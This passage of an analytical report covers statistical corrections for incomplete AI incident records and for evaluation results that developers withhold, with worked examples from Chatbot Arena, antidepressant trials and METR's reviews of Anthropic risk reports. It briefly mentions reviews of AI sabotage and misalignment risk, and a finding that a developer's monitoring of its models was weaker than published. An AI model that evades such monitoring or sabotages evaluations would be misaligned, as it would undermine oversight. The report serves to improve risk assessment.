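Mengesha and colleagues also estimated the probability of each classification. They assumed, as a rough judgement, that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5, then drew many random values from those ranges. They report a 58.6% probability of "mitigating" (more use, less harm per use), 31.6% of "unclassifiable" and 9.8% of "escalating" (harm per use rising while use grows or holds steady).

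The model's probability that harm per conversation fell is about 82%. The published figure is 58.6% because the study shifts weight from the other categories to "unclassifiable" according to how uncertain the direction of each trend is. This makes the published figures more cautious, but they are no longer ordinary probabilities, and a risk model that used 58.6% as one would understate the evidence for a fall.

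The 82% also depends on the rough judgement about how wrong the harm estimates could be. It would be about 90% if they could be wrong only by a factor of 1.5, and about 74% if they could be wrong by a factor of three. The study has no formal method for choosing between these factors. It also draws harm and exposure independently, although it calculated harm from exposure, so errors in user numbers add uncertainty to the model when they should cancel out.

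This is a form of Bayesian sensitivity analysis, in which the analyst puts a prior on the unknown bias. Dominitz and Manski object that analysts often have no credible basis for choosing that prior. Suppose the register in which 30% of incidents are severe contains exactly a quarter of all incidents, and the analyst treats every severe share from 0% to 100% as equally likely among the missing ones. This prior, though meant to be neutral, produces an average estimate of 45% for the true severe share and a 70% probability that the register understates it.

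Bounds avoid this problem, but they don't show which values within the range are more likely. A prior can use information about p from an audit, and expected losses can't be calculated without one. A sensible compromise is to report the bounds first, then the probability under a stated prior, so readers can see how much the prior adds.

Trying a few values of p and reporting the estimate for each is a poor substitute for bounds. Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, criticise this kind of sensitivity analysis because often none of the chosen assumptions is realistic. An analyst who tries p = 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 gets three precise estimates, all of which are wrong if p is 0.05.

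Srivastava and Sah suggest using E-values, along with Manski's bounds, to check results from incident databases. An E-value measures how strong a hidden third factor would have to be to explain away an association. For a risk ratio RR above 1, it is

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For a ratio below 1, the analyst uses its inverse. The chatbot result has an inverse of 1.8, which gives an E-value of 3.0. A hidden factor, such as very long conversations, would need a risk ratio of at least 3 with both the year and harmful responses to explain the whole fall. Even that would be enough only in an extreme case, for example if all conversations in 2024 and a third of those in 2025 were very long, and very long conversations were three times as likely to turn harmful.

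E-values address hidden differences between the groups being compared, but the main worry with incident records is that people detected or reported incidents differently in the two periods. Such a difference changes the ratio directly, so a factor of 1.8 is enough to erase the fall. Quoting the E-value of 3.0 would overstate how robust the result is.

### Are bounds too wide to be useful?

Manski recounts that the statistician William Cochran helped propose worst-case calculations for surveys in the 1950s but later decided the results were too large to be useful. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) similarly criticizes worst-case bounds on a treatment's effect because they often can't show whether the treatment helps or harms.

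Manski argues that if the bounds are wide, the data and the believable assumptions don't support a stronger conclusion. A single estimate would hide this uncertainty without reducing it. But ignoring good information is also a mistake, one that Dominitz and Manski call nihilism. An analyst would make this mistake by reporting 7.5% to 82.5% for robotaxi crashes despite good reason to think that severe crashes are at least as likely to be recorded as less severe ones.

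Bounds that are too wide for one purpose can still be useful for another. By 6 April 2020, Italy had tested only 1.2% of its population for COVID-19. Manski and Molinari assumed that people who had been tested were at least as likely to be infected as people who hadn't, and that between 10% and 40% of negative results were wrong. Under these assumptions, between 0.3% and 51% of Italians had been infected, a range too wide to be very informative.

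Yet the same analysis showed that at most 8.6% of infected people had died by then, compared with 12.5% of confirmed cases. That limit depends only on the lowest possible number of infections, which the false negatives raised. It also assumes that the count of deaths was accurate, and Manski and Molinari caution that it may not have been.

With better data, bounds can be fairly narrow. Mengesha and colleagues found 537 US reports of self-driving vehicle crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, and estimated that the vehicles drove 57 million and 187 million miles in those years. The 2025 mileage is uncertain because they scaled up Waymo's mileage using the average of two figures for its share of the total, 49% and 68%. Using each figure separately gives a range of about 137 to 234 million miles, which puts the 2025 crash rate between 4.4 and 7.5 per million miles, down from 9.4 in 2024.

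Uncertainty about Waymo's share therefore cannot explain the fall, but a change in reporting might. The regulator revised its crash-reporting order in June 2025. At the lower mileage, a drop of about a fifth in the share of crashes that companies reported would explain the whole fall.

Wide bounds can also support a decision. Suppose a register contains 100 of a company's 400 incidents from last year, and 30 of the 100 are severe. The company could spend $1 million on a safeguard that would prevent a year's worth of severe incidents, which cost $20,000 each. If severe incidents are at least as likely to be recorded as mild ones, the company had between 30 and 120 severe incidents last year.

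If there were only 30 severe incidents, the safeguard would save $0.6 million, and buying it would lose the company $0.4 million. If there were 120, it would save $2.4 million, and not buying it would mean missing a net gain of $1.4 million. Manski favours the minimax-regret rule, which is to choose the option with the smaller worst-case loss compared with the best choice in hindsight. Under this rule, the company should buy the safeguard. If severe incidents are also at most three times as likely to be recorded, there were at least 50 of them, and the safeguard would at least pay for itself.

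## Correcting for evaluation results that developers do not publish

Published evaluation results, like incident registers, are incomplete. Developers test what a model can do and how it behaves, then choose which results to publish. Experts may rely on those results when they estimate an attacker's chance of success for a risk model like that of Murray and colleagues. If developers publish mostly reassuring results, the experts will underestimate the risk, even if an analyst carefully corrects the incident count. Incident-reporting laws do little to fix this, because a bad test result usually isn't an incident.

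### How results go missing

A company may want to know how often its new chatbot gives harmful answers to people in a crisis but decide not to run the test, which leaves no result to publish. It may run the test and withhold the result, or run it five times and publish only the lowest harm rate. If it drops the model before release, the results usually stay inside the company, even if employees keep using the model. It may also publish a full report with some passages blacked out.

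A redaction shows outsiders that something is missing, but a withheld result looks the same to them as a test that nobody ran. If a company runs an evaluation five times and publishes only the lowest harm rate, its disclosure looks complete unless it mentions the other four runs.

Outsiders normally learn about a model when it is released, so unreleased models are easy to overlook. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which describes the company's models as of 15 July, is unusual because it covers one that only staff could use. Anthropic calls it Model 2 and judged it slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz considers several reasons, some innocent and some worrying, why a company might not release a model. His trust in the report depends on Anthropic not having left out something worse without saying so.

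### The selection model

A selection model describes how the chance of publication depends on the result. Let f(x) be the probability density of a test result x before anyone decides whether to publish it, and let w(x) be the chance that the company publishes a result of x. The probability that a result falls close to x and also gets published is proportional to f(x) × w(x). Dividing by the overall chance of publication, which is the same product added up over every possible result, gives the density of published results:

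g(x) = f(x) · w(x) / ∫ f(u) · w(u) du

The bias comes only from how w changes with x. If w is the same for every result, it cancels out. For example, a company that publishes a random half of its results leaves outsiders with less data but doesn't mislead them.

Suppose the chatbot's true harm rate is 10%. A test with 225 prompts estimates this rate with a standard error of 2 percentage points, and the results are roughly normally distributed. If the company publishes every result below 10% and one in five of those above, the average published result is 8.9%.

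An analyst who knows w can estimate the true rate by finding the value that makes the published result most likely under g. Suppose the company publishes a harm rate of 9%. If it would have published any result, the best estimate is 9%. If it would have published only one in five results above 10%, the best estimate is 10.1%, and if it would have published none of them, 12.3%. An analyst can't tell from the published figure which of these estimates is right, just as they can't tell from an incident count how likely incidents were to be recorded.

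### The best of several runs

Publishing the best of several runs is a selection model with known weights. When a company runs a test five times independently, a run with a harm rate of x is the lowest if the other four come out higher. So w(x) = (1 − F(x))⁴, where F(x) is the chance of a result below x. Each run has a one in five chance of being the lowest, and dividing by 1/5 gives

g(x) = 5 · f(x) · (1 − F(x))⁴

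For a normal distribution, the mean of this density is 1.16 standard errors below the true rate. With a standard error of 2 points, the average understatement is about 2.3 points, so a chatbot with a true harm rate of 10% will typically appear to have a rate of 7.7%. The published rate is too low 97% of the time, because it is too high only if all five runs overestimate the true rate.

| Number of runs | Average understatement, in standard errors | With a standard error of 2 points |
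|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.7 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.3 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 4.0 points |

An analyst who knows the number of runs can add the understatement back. If the analyst knows only that there were between 1 and 27 runs, the corrected value for a published 7.7% could be anywhere from 7.7% to 11.7%. The company also wastes information by choosing the lowest result. Averaging the five runs would have removed the bias and cut the standard error from 2 points to 0.9.

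These figures assume that each run uses fresh prompts. If all five runs use the same 225 prompts, they share any error from an unusually easy or hard set, so the understatement from picking the lowest run comes only from variation between runs. If that variation has a standard deviation of 1 point, the understatement falls to about 1.2 points.

Companies often test several versions of a model instead of one version several times. Some of the best version's lead is then real. Let σ be the standard error of each test, τ the standard deviation of the versions' true harm rates, and m the number of standard errors from the table. On average, the published rate understates the chosen version's own true rate by

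m · σ² / √(σ² + τ²)

If there are five versions and σ and τ are both 2 points, the best-scoring version appears 3.3 points better than the average version, and half of that lead is due to chance.

The best-documented case of AI developers withholding evaluation results involves Chatbot Arena, which measures users' preferences rather than safety. The site shows people two anonymous answers, asks which they prefer, and ranks language models by the results. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that the organisers let a few large companies test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in the run-up to its Llama 4 release.

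If all 27 versions had been equally good, the best score would have been two standard errors too high on average. They probably weren't, so part of the winner's lead was real. But customers benefit from that part only if they get the winning version, and Singh and colleagues found no guarantee that the version on the leaderboard matches the one a company sells.

Private testing also gives companies data to train on. In a controlled experiment, Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0% to 70%, and the model's win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Correcting for selecting the best of 27 results wouldn't remove this advantage, because the model really is better at that kind of test, though it may not be much better at anything else.

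Several employees of Cohere, a company that competes on the leaderboard, co-wrote the study, which grew out of a complaint that the site showed Cohere's model to users less often than its rivals'. The study discloses this, and it doesn't affect the arithmetic. The study first recommends keeping every score public, with no option to retract it. It also suggests limiting private versions, for example to three at a time. That would cut the bias in each batch to 0.85 standard errors, but a company could still test 27 versions in nine batches. Permanent publication would also solve this problem, because anyone could count the scores.

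### Estimating the weights from many studies

When companies withhold results, w is unknown, but medical statisticians have three main ways to learn something about it from a large set of comparable studies.

Larry Hedges and Jack Vevea's weight-function model sorts published studies into bands by p-value. (A p-value is the chance of a result at least as favourable if the treatment did nothing, and is unrelated to the recording probability p.) Studies with a p-value below 0.025 might get a weight of 1, and all others an unknown weight v. The model assumes that true effects follow a normal distribution, which determines how many studies should fall into each band. If the distribution that fits the significant studies implies 40 non-significant ones but the journals contain only 10, v is about 0.25.

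The estimate of v depends on those 10 studies, so its relative standard error is at least 32% (1/√10). If the journals contained only one non-significant study, the analyst would know very little about v. A different assumption about the spread of true effects would also change the expected 40.

In the Copas model, named after the statistician John Copas, publication depends on a study's size as well as its result. Each study has a hidden score, a + b/s plus random noise, where s is the study's standard error, and it reaches a journal if the score is above zero. A correlation ρ between this noise and the error in the study's result represents the selection. If the studies all measure the same true value, the average error in a published result is

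ρ · s · φ(a + b/s) / Φ(a + b/s)

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is the area to its left. If ρ is −0.5 and s is 2 points, a harm rate from a study with a 50% chance of publication is too low by 0.8 points on average. For a study with a 20% chance, the error is 1.4 points. The data say little about a and b, so analysts usually try a range of values and see how far the overall estimate moves.

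A simpler method is the funnel plot, which shows each study's result against its standard error. Large studies should cluster near the true value and small ones should scatter widely on both sides, forming a funnel. If one bottom corner is empty, small studies with unwelcome results may be missing. But small studies can also get different results for other reasons, such as having sicker patients. A handful of points also has no clear shape, so a common rule of thumb is to use the plot only with at least ten studies.

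AI developers seldom produce ten comparable studies. Each company tests its own model with its own prompts and definition of harm, then replaces the model within months. If ten companies publish harm rates, the rates will differ because the chatbots differ, and an analyst can't separate those differences from the effect of selection. For most AI evaluations, these selection models are therefore useful only for calculating how an estimate would change under an assumed w.

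### What the regulator's files revealed about antidepressants

Medicine has a good check on such methods because the US drug regulator, the FDA, knows about trials that never appear in a journal. Companies must register every trial they intend to use to get a drug approved. In 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants with the published articles. The files covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients, according to *Effectiveness of antidepressants*.

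The FDA judged 38 of the trials positive and 36 negative or questionable. *Reporting bias in medical research* recounts that journals published 37 of the positive trials but only 14 of the others, and that 11 of those 14 articles presented the outcome as positive. A doctor reading the journals would have seen positive results in 48 of 51 published trials (94%), although the FDA judged only 51% of all the trials positive. The published effects were also 32% larger than those in the FDA's files.

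With the complete list, w is easy to calculate. Positive trials had a 97% chance of publication, compared with 39% for negative or questionable ones. Only 8% of the 36 negative or questionable trials were published as anything other than a success.

The published trials alone gave little sign of reporting bias. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* presents funnel plots of these trials for all 12 drugs, and none looks lopsided. Yet using the FDA's figures reduced the estimated benefit of every drug, by between 10% and 41%. The 51 published trials amounted to only about four per drug, which made bias hard to detect with funnel plots, and many AI evaluations would offer even fewer data points. *A test for reporting bias in trial networks* presents a method that is meant to get around this shortage by testing for bias across a whole network of trials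 at once.

Journals published every trial of two of the drugs, but the benefit was still 10–11% smaller in the FDA's data than in the articles because some articles reported their analyses selectively. Counting unpublished trials would not have revealed this. An AI company could also report selectively by publishing a result for every test but choosing the prompts or the scoring rule after running the tests.

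Even the FDA's public files had gaps that depended on the results. *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits* used data on six antidepressants requested under freedom of information law. The documents lacked the average improvement for nine trials, all of which had failed to show a significant benefit. The researchers found four of the nine in a public register run by the manufacturer GlaxoSmithKline.

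A 2007 US law extended public registration of trials and required companies to post the results of many of them. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* adds 31 trials of drugs approved after 2008 to Turner's 74. Subtracting Turner's trials from its totals shows how publication changed.

| FDA's verdict | Published, older drugs | Published, newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
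| Positive | 37 of 38 (97%) | 15 of 15 (100%) |
| Negative or questionable | 14 of 36 (39%) | 11 of 16 (69%) |

The improvement is encouraging but uncertain, since chance alone would produce a gap this large about 7% of the time. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, also found that the bias was smaller for newer drugs but had not disappeared. Even published articles could mislead. Of all 52 negative or questionable trials, old and new, 10 were reported as positive because the articles omitted unfavourable outcomes or replaced the main outcome with a more favourable one. Another five had abstracts that made the drug sound effective. Only 10 of the 52 (19%) were published without either problem.

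### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The closest AI equivalent of the FDA's files is the material that outside evaluators see inside companies. METR, the non-profit that agreed to investigate the break-ins during Anthropic's tests, has reviewed Anthropic's risk claims several times since 2025, with different levels of access.

In a 2025 pilot on the risk of sabotage by AI models, METR could read the passages that Anthropic had redacted and check whether Anthropic had good reasons for redacting them, according to *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*. In early 2026, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little catastrophic risk through automated research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* drew on non-public material and concluded that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support that claim.

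METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. Readers who trust METR can treat the published evidence as roughly complete.

METR published two reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. The first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed the review but did neither. The reviewers' best guess was that catastrophic risk from misalignment was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Based on examples missing from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The withheld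 evidence was therefore less favorable to Anthropic than the published evidence, but w can't be estimated from one case.

The second, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), came out on 5 November. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

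The public and private versions of the August report also differed in how they described AI's speedup of Anthropic's research. The public version said "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true factor was above 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public wording was consistent with the central estimate, but would have been equally consistent with a factor of 1.2.

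On the same day, METR published a much deeper investigation, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They also saw scores for unreleased models, which made a lasting acceleration look more plausible than a single jump. But they didn't ask to try those models, so they depended on Anthropic's measurements.

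Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised them. In their main analysis, an index of benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa notes that METR thought most of these methods fitted the data about equally well.

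Choosing which of several analyses to publish creates the same problem as publishing only the best of several test runs. Without falsifying anything, a company could have published the 1.1 to play down its progress or the 2.9 to impress investors. METR published the whole range, so readers can see how much the choice of method matters. The 95% interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score, so 1.3 to 3 is the better range for a risk model.

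Readers can't check how METR arrived at that range. METR reports that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, including intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Much of the redacted material had more than one plausible interpretation, so another evaluator might have reached a different conclusion from the same evidence. Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions was that the information could help other developers move faster.

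### What silence shows

In the simplest theory, a company that stays silent about a test has the worst possible result. A company with an excellent result will publish it. Readers then expect less of the companies that stay silent, so a company with a merely good result also gains by publishing. The same reasoning applies to each lower result, down to the worst. The theory assumes that publishing costs nothing and that readers know the company ran the test.

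Both conditions nearly held for antidepressants, but only for people who could see the FDA's files. Of the 23 registered trials that never appeared in a journal, 22 had negative or questionable results. Without the register, nobody could have concluded this, because readers can't notice that results are missing from a trial they have never heard of.

For AI tests, an analyst can use Bayes' rule to work out how much silence should count. Let π be the probability, before considering the silence, that the model does badly on a test. If the company publishes good results with probability G and bad ones with probability B, the probability that the model does badly, given silence, is

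π(1 − B) / [π(1 − B) + (1 − π)(1 − G)]

The table starts from π = 20%.

| What the analyst believes about the company | G | B | Chance that the model does badly, given silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| It ran the test and usually publishes good results | 90% | 10% | 69% |
| It has the same habits, but there is a 50% chance that it never ran the test | 90% | 10% | 30% |
| It ran the test but seldom publishes anything | 30% | 10% | 24% |
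| It ran the test but keeps every result secret | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| It ran the test and keeps only dangerous findings secret | 90% | 0% | 71% |

Analysts can use a company's publication record to help estimate G, the probability that it publishes a good result. If it published a result for each of its last four models, a uniform prior gives an average publication probability of 83%. If G is 83% and B, the probability that it publishes a bad result, is 10%, then silence about the fifth model raises the chance of a bad result from 20% to 57%. Analysts have much less evidence for estimating G if the company has never published that kind of test.

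The last two rows of the table both describe secrecy for security reasons, but they support different conclusions. If a company keeps all its tests on biological weapons secret, whatever they show, its silence is no evidence about the latest model. If it would announce that a model is useless to terrorists but would hide the opposite result for everyone's safety, its silence is strong evidence that the model is dangerous. The inference depends on whether the company would also have withheld a reassuring result, even if its motive is good in both cases. A 50% chance that a blanket secrecy rule covers the test weakens the evidence by the same amount as a 50% chance that nobody ran it.

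Anthropic's reason for the redactions falls between these two cases. A rival would learn more from the methods behind fast progress than from evidence that progress had stalled, so heavy redaction is perhaps weak evidence of fast progress. METR's published verdict is far better evidence, because METR saw the redacted material.

During the METR assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped it before METR had reached any conclusion on the question, so Anthropic can't have been reacting to an unwelcome finding by METR. But it may have had a good idea of its own figures, so the cancellation is some evidence that the safety share was unflatteringly low. The strength of that evidence depends on how often Anthropic drops checks for ordinary reasons, such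 as a lack of staff time, and outsiders have no data on that.

### Registration and outside access

Statistical correction takes little work and can be done without anyone's permission, but for AI the result depends mostly on the assumed value of w. Where even a rough value is hard to defend, the bounds in the previous section better reflect the uncertainty. Registration and outside access, by contrast, produce the missing information.

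Under preregistration, a company states before testing which tests it will run, how many times, how it will score them and which result it will report. If the company keeps to the plan, this completely solves the problem of reporting the best of five runs as if it were the only one, because readers know there were five. Readers can also spot a withheld result, because a test in the plan has no published result. A company that can't reveal a sensitive test in advance could deposit the plan with an evaluator.

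Registration doesn't force anyone to publish, though, as the 23 unpublished antidepressant trials show. Companies can also switch outcomes unnoticed unless someone compares the published result with the plan, and they can leave a test out of the register altogether. Drug makers had to register their trials because they needed the FDA's approval to sell the drug. AI developers can mostly release a model without a comparable approval, so a voluntary register would probably attract those with the least to hide.

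An outside evaluator with good access can find unregistered tests and unreleased models. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic argues that it can't publish some safety-relevant information because it is commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors, so evaluators should see it and report their conclusions.

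In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, not just their verdicts, so that outside scientists can form their own views. Publishing evidence also lets outsiders judge the evaluators, which makes it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one. Cotra accepts that there are limits. METR's report about the Hugging Face break-in, which she worked on, left out METR's prompts and code.

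The concern about friendly evaluators is reasonable even for METR, which took no payment from Anthropic beyond free use of its models. A member of the November team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. A company that dislikes a review can invite a different evaluator next time, which would make the published reviews a selected sample too.

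An analyst can still include a verdict without evidence in a risk model by treating it as the result of an imperfect test. Suppose the analyst puts the chance of high risk at 20%, and an evaluator with good access calls the risk "low" in 95% of cases where it is low and 20% of cases where it is high. A verdict of "low" reduces the chance of high risk to 5%. An evaluator who sees only what the company chose to report may miss half of the high-risk cases, and the same verdict would then reduce the chance only to 12%. Nobody has measured these error rates, but researchers could plant evidence of a serious problem in a practice file and count how many evaluators find it.

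Evaluators could also publish a few numbers that reveal almost nothing confidential. Suppose METR read all 40 of a company's results on one type of test and reported that the company had published 18 of the 20 good ones and 7 of the 20 bad ones. That gives publication rates of 90% and 35%, which an analyst can use in the selection model. An unpublished result picked at random would have an 87% chance (13 in 15) of being bad.
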